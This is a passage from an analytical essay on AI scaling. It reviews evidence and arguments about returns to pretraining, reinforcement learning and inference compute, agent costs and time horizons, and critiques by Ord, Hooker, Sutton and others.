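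For the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to forecast the rest. It predicted a ceiling of 64.5 percent, and the score leveled off near 65. A power law approaching a ceiling did much worse. Fitted to the same early results without the first 1,500 hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours instead lowered the prediction to 74 percent, while the S-curve's forecast hardly changed.

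The ceiling depends on the model and how it is trained. For one method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent. Allowing 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model, which activates only part of its network for each token, surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The training runs also reused the same roughly 53,000 problems. The model attempts each problem in groups of 16, and a group provides no feedback if every attempt succeeds. This happens more often as the model masters the problems, so diminishing returns are unsurprising. Harder problems might raise the ceiling again.

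Khatri and colleagues cite the bitter lesson because some RL methods that looked better with little compute fell behind with more. They recommend choosing methods by their fitted curves rather than their early scores. Improving an RL method can change both the slope and the ceiling of its curve, which makes Ord's use of a single slope harder to defend.

Whether the S-shape is general remained uncertain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. A logarithmic curve and an S-curve both fitted the first 200 training steps very well, and on many tests the two were nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used almost twice as much compute as at step 200.

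The model trained only on mathematics followed the logarithmic forecast more closely. The one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, and the S-curve better predicted its later average scores. Forecasts were fairly reliable for mathematics tests but much less so for programming and planning. Cheng and colleagues showed, for a simplified model of RL, that both formulas closely approximate the same process over a short range, so a good fit there is no evidence about which formula will hold later.

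The two curves can give very different predictions for a 100-fold increase in RL compute. If a score has been gaining 10 points per tenfold increase, the logarithmic curve predicts another 20. The S-curve might predict 20 if the model is still well below its ceiling, or 2 if it is close. The logarithmic curve must eventually fail on any test with a maximum score, but Cheng and colleagues' extension by a factor of two is too short to show when, and neither experiment tests anything close to a million-fold increase.

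### What AI agents cost

Inference compute grew even faster for agents, which work through long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. METR defines an agent's time horizon as how long a person takes to do tasks that the agent completes successfully half the time. In December 2025, Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the trend in time horizons doesn't account for cost. If the tasks agents can do get three times as long each year while their cost more than triples, agents become more expensive relative to people even as they improve.

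Ord used a METR chart that plotted the time horizon of several models against the money spent per task. He divided the spending by the time horizon to get an hourly cost he could compare with a software engineer's, about $120. At their most economical, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Hourly costs rose steeply as each model approached its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour.

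Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and warned that METR's trend might increasingly show what was possible instead of what was affordable. He acknowledged several weaknesses, including that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices for o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an expensive model. By February he was calling the result weak evidence of a noisy trend.

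A more basic problem with the method is that METR's chart shows the spending limit for each task, not the average cost. A higher limit lets an agent finish some tasks much longer than its time horizon, and those successes raise the estimated horizon. Suppose an agent needs $20 for a four-hour task, or $5 an hour, and succeeding at such tasks raises its time horizon to 1.6 hours. Dividing the $20 limit by 1.6 hours gives $12.50 an hour, two and a half times the true rate.

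METR's records of individual runs suggest much lower costs. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of about $1.29. Across successive leading models, successful attempts at tasks near each model's time horizon typically cost about 3 percent of what a person would have charged, with no upward trend. These figures are also biased, because agents are more likely to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length, but they are much better suited to the question than a spending limit. Longer tasks take more compute, but there is only weak evidence that agents are becoming more expensive relative to people.

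### The change of slope in 2024

The ECI is the clearest evidence on whether overall progress changed when reasoning models arrived. Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the models that had set a new record on release. It found that the record rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The 90 percent interval for the speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

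The best-fitting date, 8 April 2024, is evidence against crediting reasoning models with the faster growth, because OpenAI announced o1 five months later. Even the 90 percent interval, from March 2023 to August 2024, ends before the announcement. But the requirement that the lines meet may have made the estimated date too early. If o1 caused a sudden jump as well as faster growth, a continuous line could reach the higher level only if its steeper part began earlier.

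Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight types of curve predicted later results on four measures. On three of the four measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and a combined set of mathematics tests, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

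The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not concentrated their RL training on that kind of task. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. Ord therefore thinks benchmark results are now a weaker guide than they used to be to abilities that nobody tests. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope harder to detect.

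Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. But this comparison is partly between later and earlier models, because the line for other models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and Epoch AI counts every model released after that as a reasoning model.

Closely related models allow a better comparison. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained network as DeepSeek-V3. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI and V3 scored 133.1, a gain equal to about a year of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI's estimates imply that R1 took about 18 percent more total training compute than V3. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model. The version that reasoned at length scored 144.8, and the one that answered directly scored 139.0. The difference of about six points in each pair supports the idea of a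 jump, though two pairs are too few to explain why later models also improved faster.

### A return to scale or a new method

Within a few months of each other in 2024, developers increased RL training, models began to produce long reasoning, and users used more compute on each answer. Epoch AI says that these changes are hard to separate. All three are ways of using compute, so the acceleration still depended on scale.

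R1 gained as much from a little extra training as earlier models had gained from a year of larger runs and better methods, so the improvement did not come from more of the same scaling either. Someone had to find a training method that made long reasoning useful before using more compute for it was worthwhile. Similarly, supercomputers became worthwhile in Go only after the invention of Monte Carlo tree search.

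The shift to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning fits the bitter lesson well. Reinforcement learning is a general way of learning from attempts, and long reasoning is a form of search in which a model tries possible approaches and discards the bad ones. The shift fits the case for scale less well, because in early 2025 a company could gain more from a new method than from a pretraining run ten times as large.

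Pretraining remained essential, because RL builds on what a model can already do. Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies their model used on 240 questions before and after RL training. Across 16 attempts per question, the average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, but others may have been too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

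Their results on harder tasks were similarly mixed. On a planning puzzle that the base model almost never solved, RL raised success on a single attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share of puzzles solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. On many mathematics tests, however, the trained model did better than the base model with one attempt but worse with 1,024. RL made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, but the trained model sometimes failed on problems that the base model had solved on rare attempts.

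A larger or better pretrained model gives RL more to select from, which is consistent with the higher ceiling that Khatri and colleagues found for their larger model. Bengio and colleagues also report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, but that more pretraining compute still makes models better. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 confirm this. Ord expects companies to keep dividing their compute among pretraining, RL and inference, perhaps in a ratio of 3:1:2.

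The faster pace could be temporary. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst suggested that developers were scaling up methods that are expensive to scale but had started from a very low level, which is also Ord's view of RL. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) also forecast a slowdown. It proposed separate curves for the contributions of base models and reasoning, each rising quickly and then slowing. It put the turning point for base models at November 2024 and the one for reasoning at June 2026. Overall ability would then level off, while METR's exponential trend would keep rising. The forecast appeared in February 2026, so the second turning point was extrapolated from a curve that had not yet slowed.

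The ECI results up to September could not settle whether a plateau had begun in July. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 points on 9 June, and none of the models released by mid-August beat it. By then the trend pointed to 164.5, but the record was still within the 90 percent prediction interval, and earlier records had also lasted more than two months. METR's October assessment put Anthropic's recent progress at about twice the earlier pace, which is hard to reconcile with a July plateau.

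## 2025 to 2026: do the scaling laws show poor returns?

AI systems have improved faster since 2024 than before, but the loss curves that developers used to justify larger models are as flat as ever. The philosopher Toby Ord examined this mismatch in *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought released in January 2025. He argued that the scaling laws, which developers usually cite as evidence that scaling works well, show it working badly.

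### Compute as the twentieth power of accuracy

To make the returns easier to picture, Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues had found that loss falls as C^(−0.05), which gives

a = 1/L ∝ C^0.05, and so C ∝ a^20.

Doubling the accuracy then takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. By the same step, the data needed grows as the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of the problem's size, but Ord points out that they rarely have powers above 3 in mind.

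In Kaplan and colleagues' chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 nats as compute rises a millionfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop/s-days. The models at the upper end of that range were still tiny, and training GPT-3 later took about 36,000 times as much compute. Ord thinks the chart misleads because both axes are logarithmic and each is stretched to fit the data. The line runs from corner to corner although the vertical axis covers only about half an order of magnitude.

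Ord also applies Kaplan and colleagues' law to the GPT models. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By that law, each step should lower the loss by 19 percent and raise accuracy, in Ord's sense, by 24 percent. People noticed the difference, but Ord replies that anyone would hope to notice 70 times the resources. In *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, an interview recorded in May 2025, he compares a £1 wine with a £70 one.

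He thinks better algorithms do not fix the poor returns, because they reduce the compute needed at every point on the curve but leave the power at 20. He concludes that the laws are proof of "poor but predictable scaling".

Ord still does not think companies were foolish to scale. Academic computer scientists would have ruled out an experiment larger than any their departments had run, but a company could spend $100 million on one and perhaps ten times that on the next. Scaling might also produce a system that could replace more than half of human labour, which would justify very high costs. Each model might earn enough to fund its successor until power, chips or data ran out, and models might eventually become good enough to improve themselves. Progress per year can therefore be impressive even when progress per dollar is poor. Ord adds that this inefficiency leaves room for a better method,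 since people become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet.

### Problems with the reciprocal of loss

Ord's arithmetic is right, but the power of 20 depends on his choice of measure. He defines accuracy as 1/L, where L is the loss. Part of the loss, E, is irreducible, so accuracy cannot exceed 1/E. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, that limit is 1/1.817, or 0.550, and Chinchilla had already reached 0.508 in 2022. If this estimate of E is right, no later model could be more than about 8 percent more accurate than Chinchilla on the same text. The measure is therefore a poor guide to what the models can do, because all progress since 2022 has to fit within that 8 percent.

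If accuracy is instead defined as the reciprocal of the reducible loss, compute grows as the 5.6th power of accuracy, and doubling accuracy takes about 50 times the compute. When the loss falls from 6 to 3 nats, perplexity falls from 403 to 20, so the typical probability that the model gives to the right token becomes 20 times as high. The millionfold increase in compute therefore produced a twentyfold improvement, and compute grew as roughly the 4.6th power of that improvement. Returns diminish on all of these measures, but how steeply depends on the measure.

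In the interview, Ord concedes that the error score may be a bad measure and says that capability as people experience it scaled "really quite well". He still finds it odd that such curves convinced people like Sutskever and Amodei, though both had expressed their belief in scale before the 2020 curves appeared. But he goes too far when he says that halving the loss again would take another million times the compute. That would bring the loss to 1.5 nats, which may well be below the irreducible loss.

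A model whose loss is near the floor may still have useful things to learn. A discussion in *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes*, on the forum LessWrong, cites experiments on other kinds of generative model. As their loss approached its limit, these models kept getting better at classification, a different task that researchers had further trained them to do. This also bears on Ord's remark that the Chinchilla results make things worse because their curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. An irreducible loss produces such a bend, but the bend doesn't show how much each remaining improvement is worth.

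His claim about algorithms is too strong as well. The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM suggests that a new design can change the exponent. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that enlarging a model during training also improved the exponent when the model saw each piece of text only once. Such changes may be rare, but at large scale they would matter most.

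### Returns that diminished from the start

Two months before Ord's essay, the economist Scott Sumner made a simpler version of the complaint in *The importance of diminishing returns*, on the website Econlib. He wrote that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know even twice as much after reading a hundred more. Sumner thought language models had the same problem, and cited as evidence a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's Orion had disappointed its makers.

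Gwern Branwen answered in the comments that this was true and that everyone in the field already knew it: "There has never been a time in AI where the returns did not diminish." Developers had measured how fast returns diminished and used the resulting power laws to design their models. The important question about the rumours was whether results had fallen below the predicted curve. Branwen later wrote in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that "diminishing returns" really means doing worse than an extrapolation of the known laws.

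He also listed what could have gone wrong with Orion. Training might have failed outright, or the model might have predicted text less well than expected. OpenAI might have used only ten times GPT-4's compute, which should bring only a subtle gain. The loss might have fallen as expected without benchmark scores improving, or the scores might have improved without impressing users. Only worse-than-expected text prediction would count against the scaling law itself.

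Later evidence fits the harmless explanation best, because Orion, released as GPT-4.5, improved about as much as the scaling laws implied for ten times the compute. Sumner replied to Branwen that his scepticism might have been correct for the wrong reason.

Ord and Branwen both think the scaling curve is predictable and that each step along it costs more than the last. Branwen's reply shows that diminishing returns are neither new nor a sign that scaling has broken down. It does not show that the next step is worth paying for, which depends on the value of what a better model can do.

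### Altman's argument from value

In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in a short essay, *Three Observations*, that the value of AI would continue to exceed its cost. He claimed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He also claimed that the social and economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows faster than exponentially, and he therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

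The first claim implies that Ord is right about nearly everything, because if intelligence is the logarithm of resources, each further point takes ten times the resources of the one before. Some evidence supports something like this relationship. o1's competition scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and loss has followed a power law over many orders of magnitude. But nobody has a unit for intelligence in general, and Altman's statement that developers can spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and keep getting predictable gains goes beyond the range experiments have covered.

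His one example of falling prices is the price per token, which dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That would be some 40-fold a year, much faster than his own rule. The price per token also leaves out the number of tokens a model needs for a task, which rose sharply once models began to reason at length.

The argument depends on the third claim, for which Altman gives no data. The logic is sound, since a value that grows faster than exponentially will eventually overtake a cost that grows exponentially, but this may take a long time. Value would grow this way if, for example, the first extra point of intelligence doubled it, the second multiplied it by 4, the third by 8, and so on.

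| Points of intelligence gained | Cost | Value | Value divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 64 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,024 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 32,768 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 2,097,152 | 2.1 |

Value in this example grows super-exponentially, as Altman says, yet an investor would lose money on each of the first five steps. With a larger multiplier at the start, every step would be profitable. Altman's description fits both cases, so we can't use it to determine which one is real.

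AI can also benefit society greatly without earning its developer much. Altman says the price of a given ability falls tenfold in a year. If he is right, users benefit hugely, but a company has little time to earn back what it spent on training before others sell the same ability for a tenth of the price.

Ord's interview suggests a way to test Altman's third observation. Suppose a company offers a better model at ten times the price. If fewer than a tenth of its customers take it, the better model earns less than the old one. If a fifth take it, revenue doubles, and a further tier with the same pattern would double it again. Comparing such figures with what each model cost to build and run would make the observation measurable. GPT-4.5 was one better, more expensive model that did not earn enough to cover its costs. One withdrawn product is weak evidence about the whole industry, but Altman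 supplied even less for the opposite view.

### How fewer mistakes lengthen tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer a more precise argument for value. People are often paid for their time, so a model's worth may depend on how long a task it can finish. Suppose a task has *t* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p* regardless of what came before, and any mistake ruins the whole task. The probability of finishing is p^t. Setting that equal to one half and solving for the number of steps gives

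H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Success on each step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99 to 99.9 percent barely changes its score on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the length of the tasks the model can manage by ten. Benchmarks made of short questions can therefore make progress appear to be stalling when it isn't.

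However, the formula does not imply better returns to compute. When *p* is close to 1, H is approximately 0.69/(1 − p), so task length is proportional to the reciprocal of the error rate. Ord took the same reciprocal of the loss. If mistakes per step fell only as C^(−0.05), doubling task length would again take a million times the compute. For task length to keep doubling, the error rate has to halve each time. How much compute that takes depends on training, which the formula does not cover.

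METR's measurements suggest that reducing mistakes has taken fairly little extra compute. The length of task that leading agents complete half the time doubled about every seven months, which means that mistakes per step halved at the same pace if every step carries the same chance of a mistake that ruins the task. If mistakes had fallen only in proportion to the reducible loss, each halving would have taken about 50 times the compute, or nearly two and a half years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. Either a small fall in loss removes a disproportionate share of mistakes, or most of the improvement came from other sources, such as better methods and longer reasoning.

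Sinha and colleagues knew their assumptions were unrealistic and tested what happens without them. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning and no outside knowledge, so any failure had to be a mistake in carrying out the steps.

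All but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model, which has 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would have taken 69 turns to fail that often. Accuracy therefore fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption that it would stay constant.

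The growing length of the conversation was part of the reason. To look for other causes, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors a model's earlier answers contained, the more it made at turn 100. Larger models handled long conversations better, but earlier errors still led them to make more. This did not happen with Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

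Larger models in each family kept going for more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because neither family had more than four sizes. They then measured how many numbers a model could add in one go with at least 80 percent success. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could add no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the simple formula, accuracy per step would be 99.81 percent for Gemini and 99.99 percent for GPT-5, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would allow a task 18 times as long.

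The experiment tests addition, which a calculator can do, and Sinha and colleagues accept that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for real work. Real tasks allow several correct routes, and an agent can often notice a mistake and undo it. The experiment is good evidence that small differences in reliability matter, but it provides little evidence of how much a longer task is worth.

### Do agents have a half-life?

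Ord had proposed much the same model for METR's more realistic tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time.

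The model predicts that the task length for 80 percent success is about a third of the length for 50 percent. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80 percent and 59 minutes at 50 percent, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For 99 percent success, the predicted length is about 1/70 of the length for 50 percent, so the same agent could reach that reliability only on tasks of under a minute. Much useful work needs such reliability. If task length doubles every seven months, agents would reach 99 percent success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50 percent.

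People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6 percent at twelve hours, but their actual rate was still above 20 percent. They may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the data may mix people of different ability.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had allowed the failure rate to change over the course of a task, using

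S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where S is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, λ sets the overall time scale, and a *k* of 1 means a constant failure rate. Every AI model came out below 1, at around 0.6, and people at 0.37. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a *k* of 0.6 raises the length it completes one time in ten from a little over three hours to more than seven. But it cuts the length for 99 percent success from 51 seconds to about three. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord notes that it gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long, so nobody knows how far agents are from being highly reliable.

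Even the falling failure rate may only reflect a mix of easier and harder tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10 percent risk of failure per step and the other half 1 percent. The average risk on the first step is 5.5 percent. After 20 steps, most attempts at the harder tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining attempts falls to 2.2 percent, though no task has become safer. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that one cannot tell this effect from a real decline using curves like METR's. Running the same task repeatedly can help separate the two, under further assumptions. Zhao cites concurrent work that did this with METR's data and found that the risk rose as a task went on.

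Zhao also tested whether a long task is just a short one with more steps added. In four experiments, two open reasoning models received a shorter and a longer version of the same problem. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain the largest part of the effect. This further weakens the derivation, because step accuracy measured on short tasks will overstate what a model can do on long ones. Making fewer mistakes still lets a model finish longer tasks, but the jump from 69 steps to 693 comes from the formula, and no experiment has found it in a real agent.

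### Hooker and the success of smaller models

Sara Hooker, a former vice-president of research at the AI company Cohere, challenged the case for scale on other grounds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she had already asked whether bigger is always better. In her 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's account of the essay, Hooker found the same trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones across two years of entries on a public leaderboard.

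These comparisons count only parameters, but compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas Falcon 180B saw about 3.5 trillion. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, Llama took roughly a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it is less than a twentieth of the size. Branwen had explained a year earlier, in his exchange with Sumner, that small models became much better than anyone in 2020 expected because developers followed the Chinchilla results and trained them on far more text. The success of small models is therefore partly evidence in favor of a scaling law.

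That explanation is incomplete, because the corrected Chinchilla formula would still give Falcon the lower loss, with about 0.11 nats of reducible loss against Llama's 0.20. Llama presumably came out ahead because of better data and training methods. Hooker is right that a developer with a better recipe can beat one with more compute.

More compute may still help a developer who already has the recipe. Sinha and colleagues compared models within a family and found that larger ones did better. A large model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with its size. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Beren agrees that larger models trained with more compute get better, but warns that scaling is harder than people now assume. Bad training settings can worsen the scaling law itself. An old, large model losing to a new, small one is therefore weak evidence about how a new, large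 one would perform.

Hooker also argues that recent progress owes as much to algorithms as to compute. But Ho and colleagues found that compute contributed more to progress in pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Some of the largest algorithmic gains also seem to appear only at large scale, which makes the effects of algorithms and compute hard to separate.

Her best argument is that scaling laws reliably predict only the pretraining loss, while predictions of performance on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent". On this view, calling an ability emergent means admitting that the scaling law didn't predict it. Models with the same loss tend to perform about equally well, whatever their size, but there are plenty of exceptions. This is a serious objection to anyone who promises investors that a larger run will produce a particular ability, though it gives no reason to expect that the ability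 won't appear.

The same investor also cites Gary Marcus's argument that the leap from GPT-1 to GPT-4 was obvious, while GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 only marginally. GPT-4 scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scores 150. At the pace of the years before April 2024, that 24-point gain would have taken three years, but OpenAI achieved it in under two and a half. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which supports Hooker's case against relying on pretraining but not the impression that progress was petering out.

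Scaling has continued since Hooker's essay. In November 2026 Epoch AI still estimated that training compute for leading models was growing fivefold a year. Hooker has meanwhile acted on her view by founding Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million for her AI*, describes the company as a bet on smaller, smarter models. The $50 million it raised is about a two-hundredth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. In a talk that year, *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, Hooker presented AutoScientist, a system that automates the choice of training recipes, as a way to change where compute improves results, which is a milder claim than her essay's title makes.

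Others are investing far more in different methods. The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* names world models, pure reinforcement learning and systems that combine neural networks with symbolic rules. As the headline suggests, people can support these alternatives and still accept that scaling works.

### The AAAI survey

For a report on where AI research is heading, released in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people. Of those who answered the question about scaling up current approaches, 76 percent thought it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the 24 researchers who worked on the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025 saw shortcomings in long-term planning,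 continual learning, structured memory and causal reasoning.

The 76 percent figure doesn't show whether a larger model is worth its price, though people often quote it as a verdict on scaling. The 2022 survey of language researchers, few of whom expected scale to be enough, doesn't show this either.

The sample is another reason for caution. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a forum post about the survey, reports that 67 percent of respondents were academics and 19 percent worked for companies, so people with access to the largest models were a minority. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Only 31 percent answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, for example, and the report warns that this group was self-selected. The 76 percent figure may therefore be based on well under 475 respondents.

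Most of the work on the report took place as reasoning models were arriving, and some of the objections it lists soon became outdated. METR's time horizons rose faster after those models appeared than before. The objection about continual learning has held up better, since the problem was still open enough in 2026 for Hooker to build a company around it.

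## 2025 to 2026: Sutton's objection to language models

Rich Sutton also thinks language models fall short at continual learning, the ability to go on learning while in use. This puts him at odds with many people who cite his essay. Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* that researchers at the leading laboratories routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it improves automatically as computation grows. They assume that language models pass this test, and point to the scaling laws.

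Sutton is unsure whether language models are an instance of the bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), he called this an interesting question. He said language models use massive computation and improve with more of it, up to the limits of the data on the internet, but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. If systems that learn from experience overtake them, he said, that will be another instance of the lesson. In 2026 he told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that language models were "both a positive example and a negative example".

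### What human text cannot teach

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, argue against relying on human data. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the text that could still improve a strong model in mathematics, programming and science. This roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate that the public stock of text will run out sometime between 2026 and 2032. They also argue that existing text does not contain the theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover.

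Their remedy is data that an agent generates by acting and observing the results, because such data can improve as the agent does. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a language a computer can check, started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians. Reinforcement learning then generated another 100 million.

The score also has to come from what happens in the world. If an expert judges a cake recipe by reading it, an agent can never learn that a recipe the expert dislikes tastes good. It could learn this from people who eat the cake and report back. Silver and Sutton call a score based on such results a grounded reward. People can still choose the goal. For example, a user who wants to get fitter could have a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and could correct the formula if it led the agent to do the wrong thing.

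Many developers hope to make up for the shortage of text by having models write more. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this was "a big mistake", because a program that generates data can only describe a small, partly wrong world. Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder, asked who would produce the data if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on holiday. A drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, could learn from its own flights, but producing synthetic data for it would require experts who already understood the problem.

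This objection does not apply to all synthetic data. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs are synthetic, but Silver and Sutton present them as an example to follow because a proof checker judged them. The objection applies better to the experiments with rephrased web text, because a person wrote the original version of every passage. The bottleneck Javed described is also easing. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, though people still did the most important parts.

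### Whether a language model has a goal

Sutton told Patel that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what would happen. He defines intelligence, following the computer scientist John McCarthy, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal. Sutton replied that it was not, because the prediction does not influence the token.

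Sutton went further and argued that text cannot give a language model prior knowledge. In his view, prior knowledge is a first guess at something the learner can later check, and without a goal, nothing makes one answer better than another.

This is a fair description of pretraining, where the next token is already fixed, but a poor one of the models people use, because developers now follow pretraining with RL training, where the model's own tokens determine whether it earns a reward. When Patel brought up the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that a model could have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics is different because working out the consequences of given assumptions is a matter of computation, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world.

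The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found these distinctions arbitrary. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, he accuses Sutton of a form of essentialism, in which a language model can never do something because it lacks a supposedly necessary property, even when people can point to the model doing it. One reader added that an intelligent servant can pursue someone else's goals. Sutton and Silver had written more favorably about language models in their paper five months before the interview. They described models that learn from running their own code, and said that the shift to experience might already have begun in language models.

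### A world too big to learn in advance

RL training does not answer Sutton's complaint about what happens after training. Developers freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. If a user does something unexpected, the model may respond to it for the rest of the conversation, but its parameters stay the same. Patel (2025) argues in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that most of the compute a language model uses goes into running it, and that the model learns nothing from this. Even under Ord's suggested split for the industry, which would give inference only a third of the total, models would learn nothing from a large amount of compute.

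Sutton and Javed base their view that learning must never stop on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. They hold this partly because the world contains other agents. Javed points out that the two largest AI systems in the world could not fully model each other, because each would be as complex as the other. Every agent must therefore rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what particular clients and colleagues want, which nobody could have taught in advance.

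Javed and Sutton think more compute won't solve this, partly because it also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, leaving it with more to model, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The same work contrasts their view with the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which networks trained on enough varied data converge on a shared model of reality. If that is right, an agent could learn in simulation and then work in the real world without further training.

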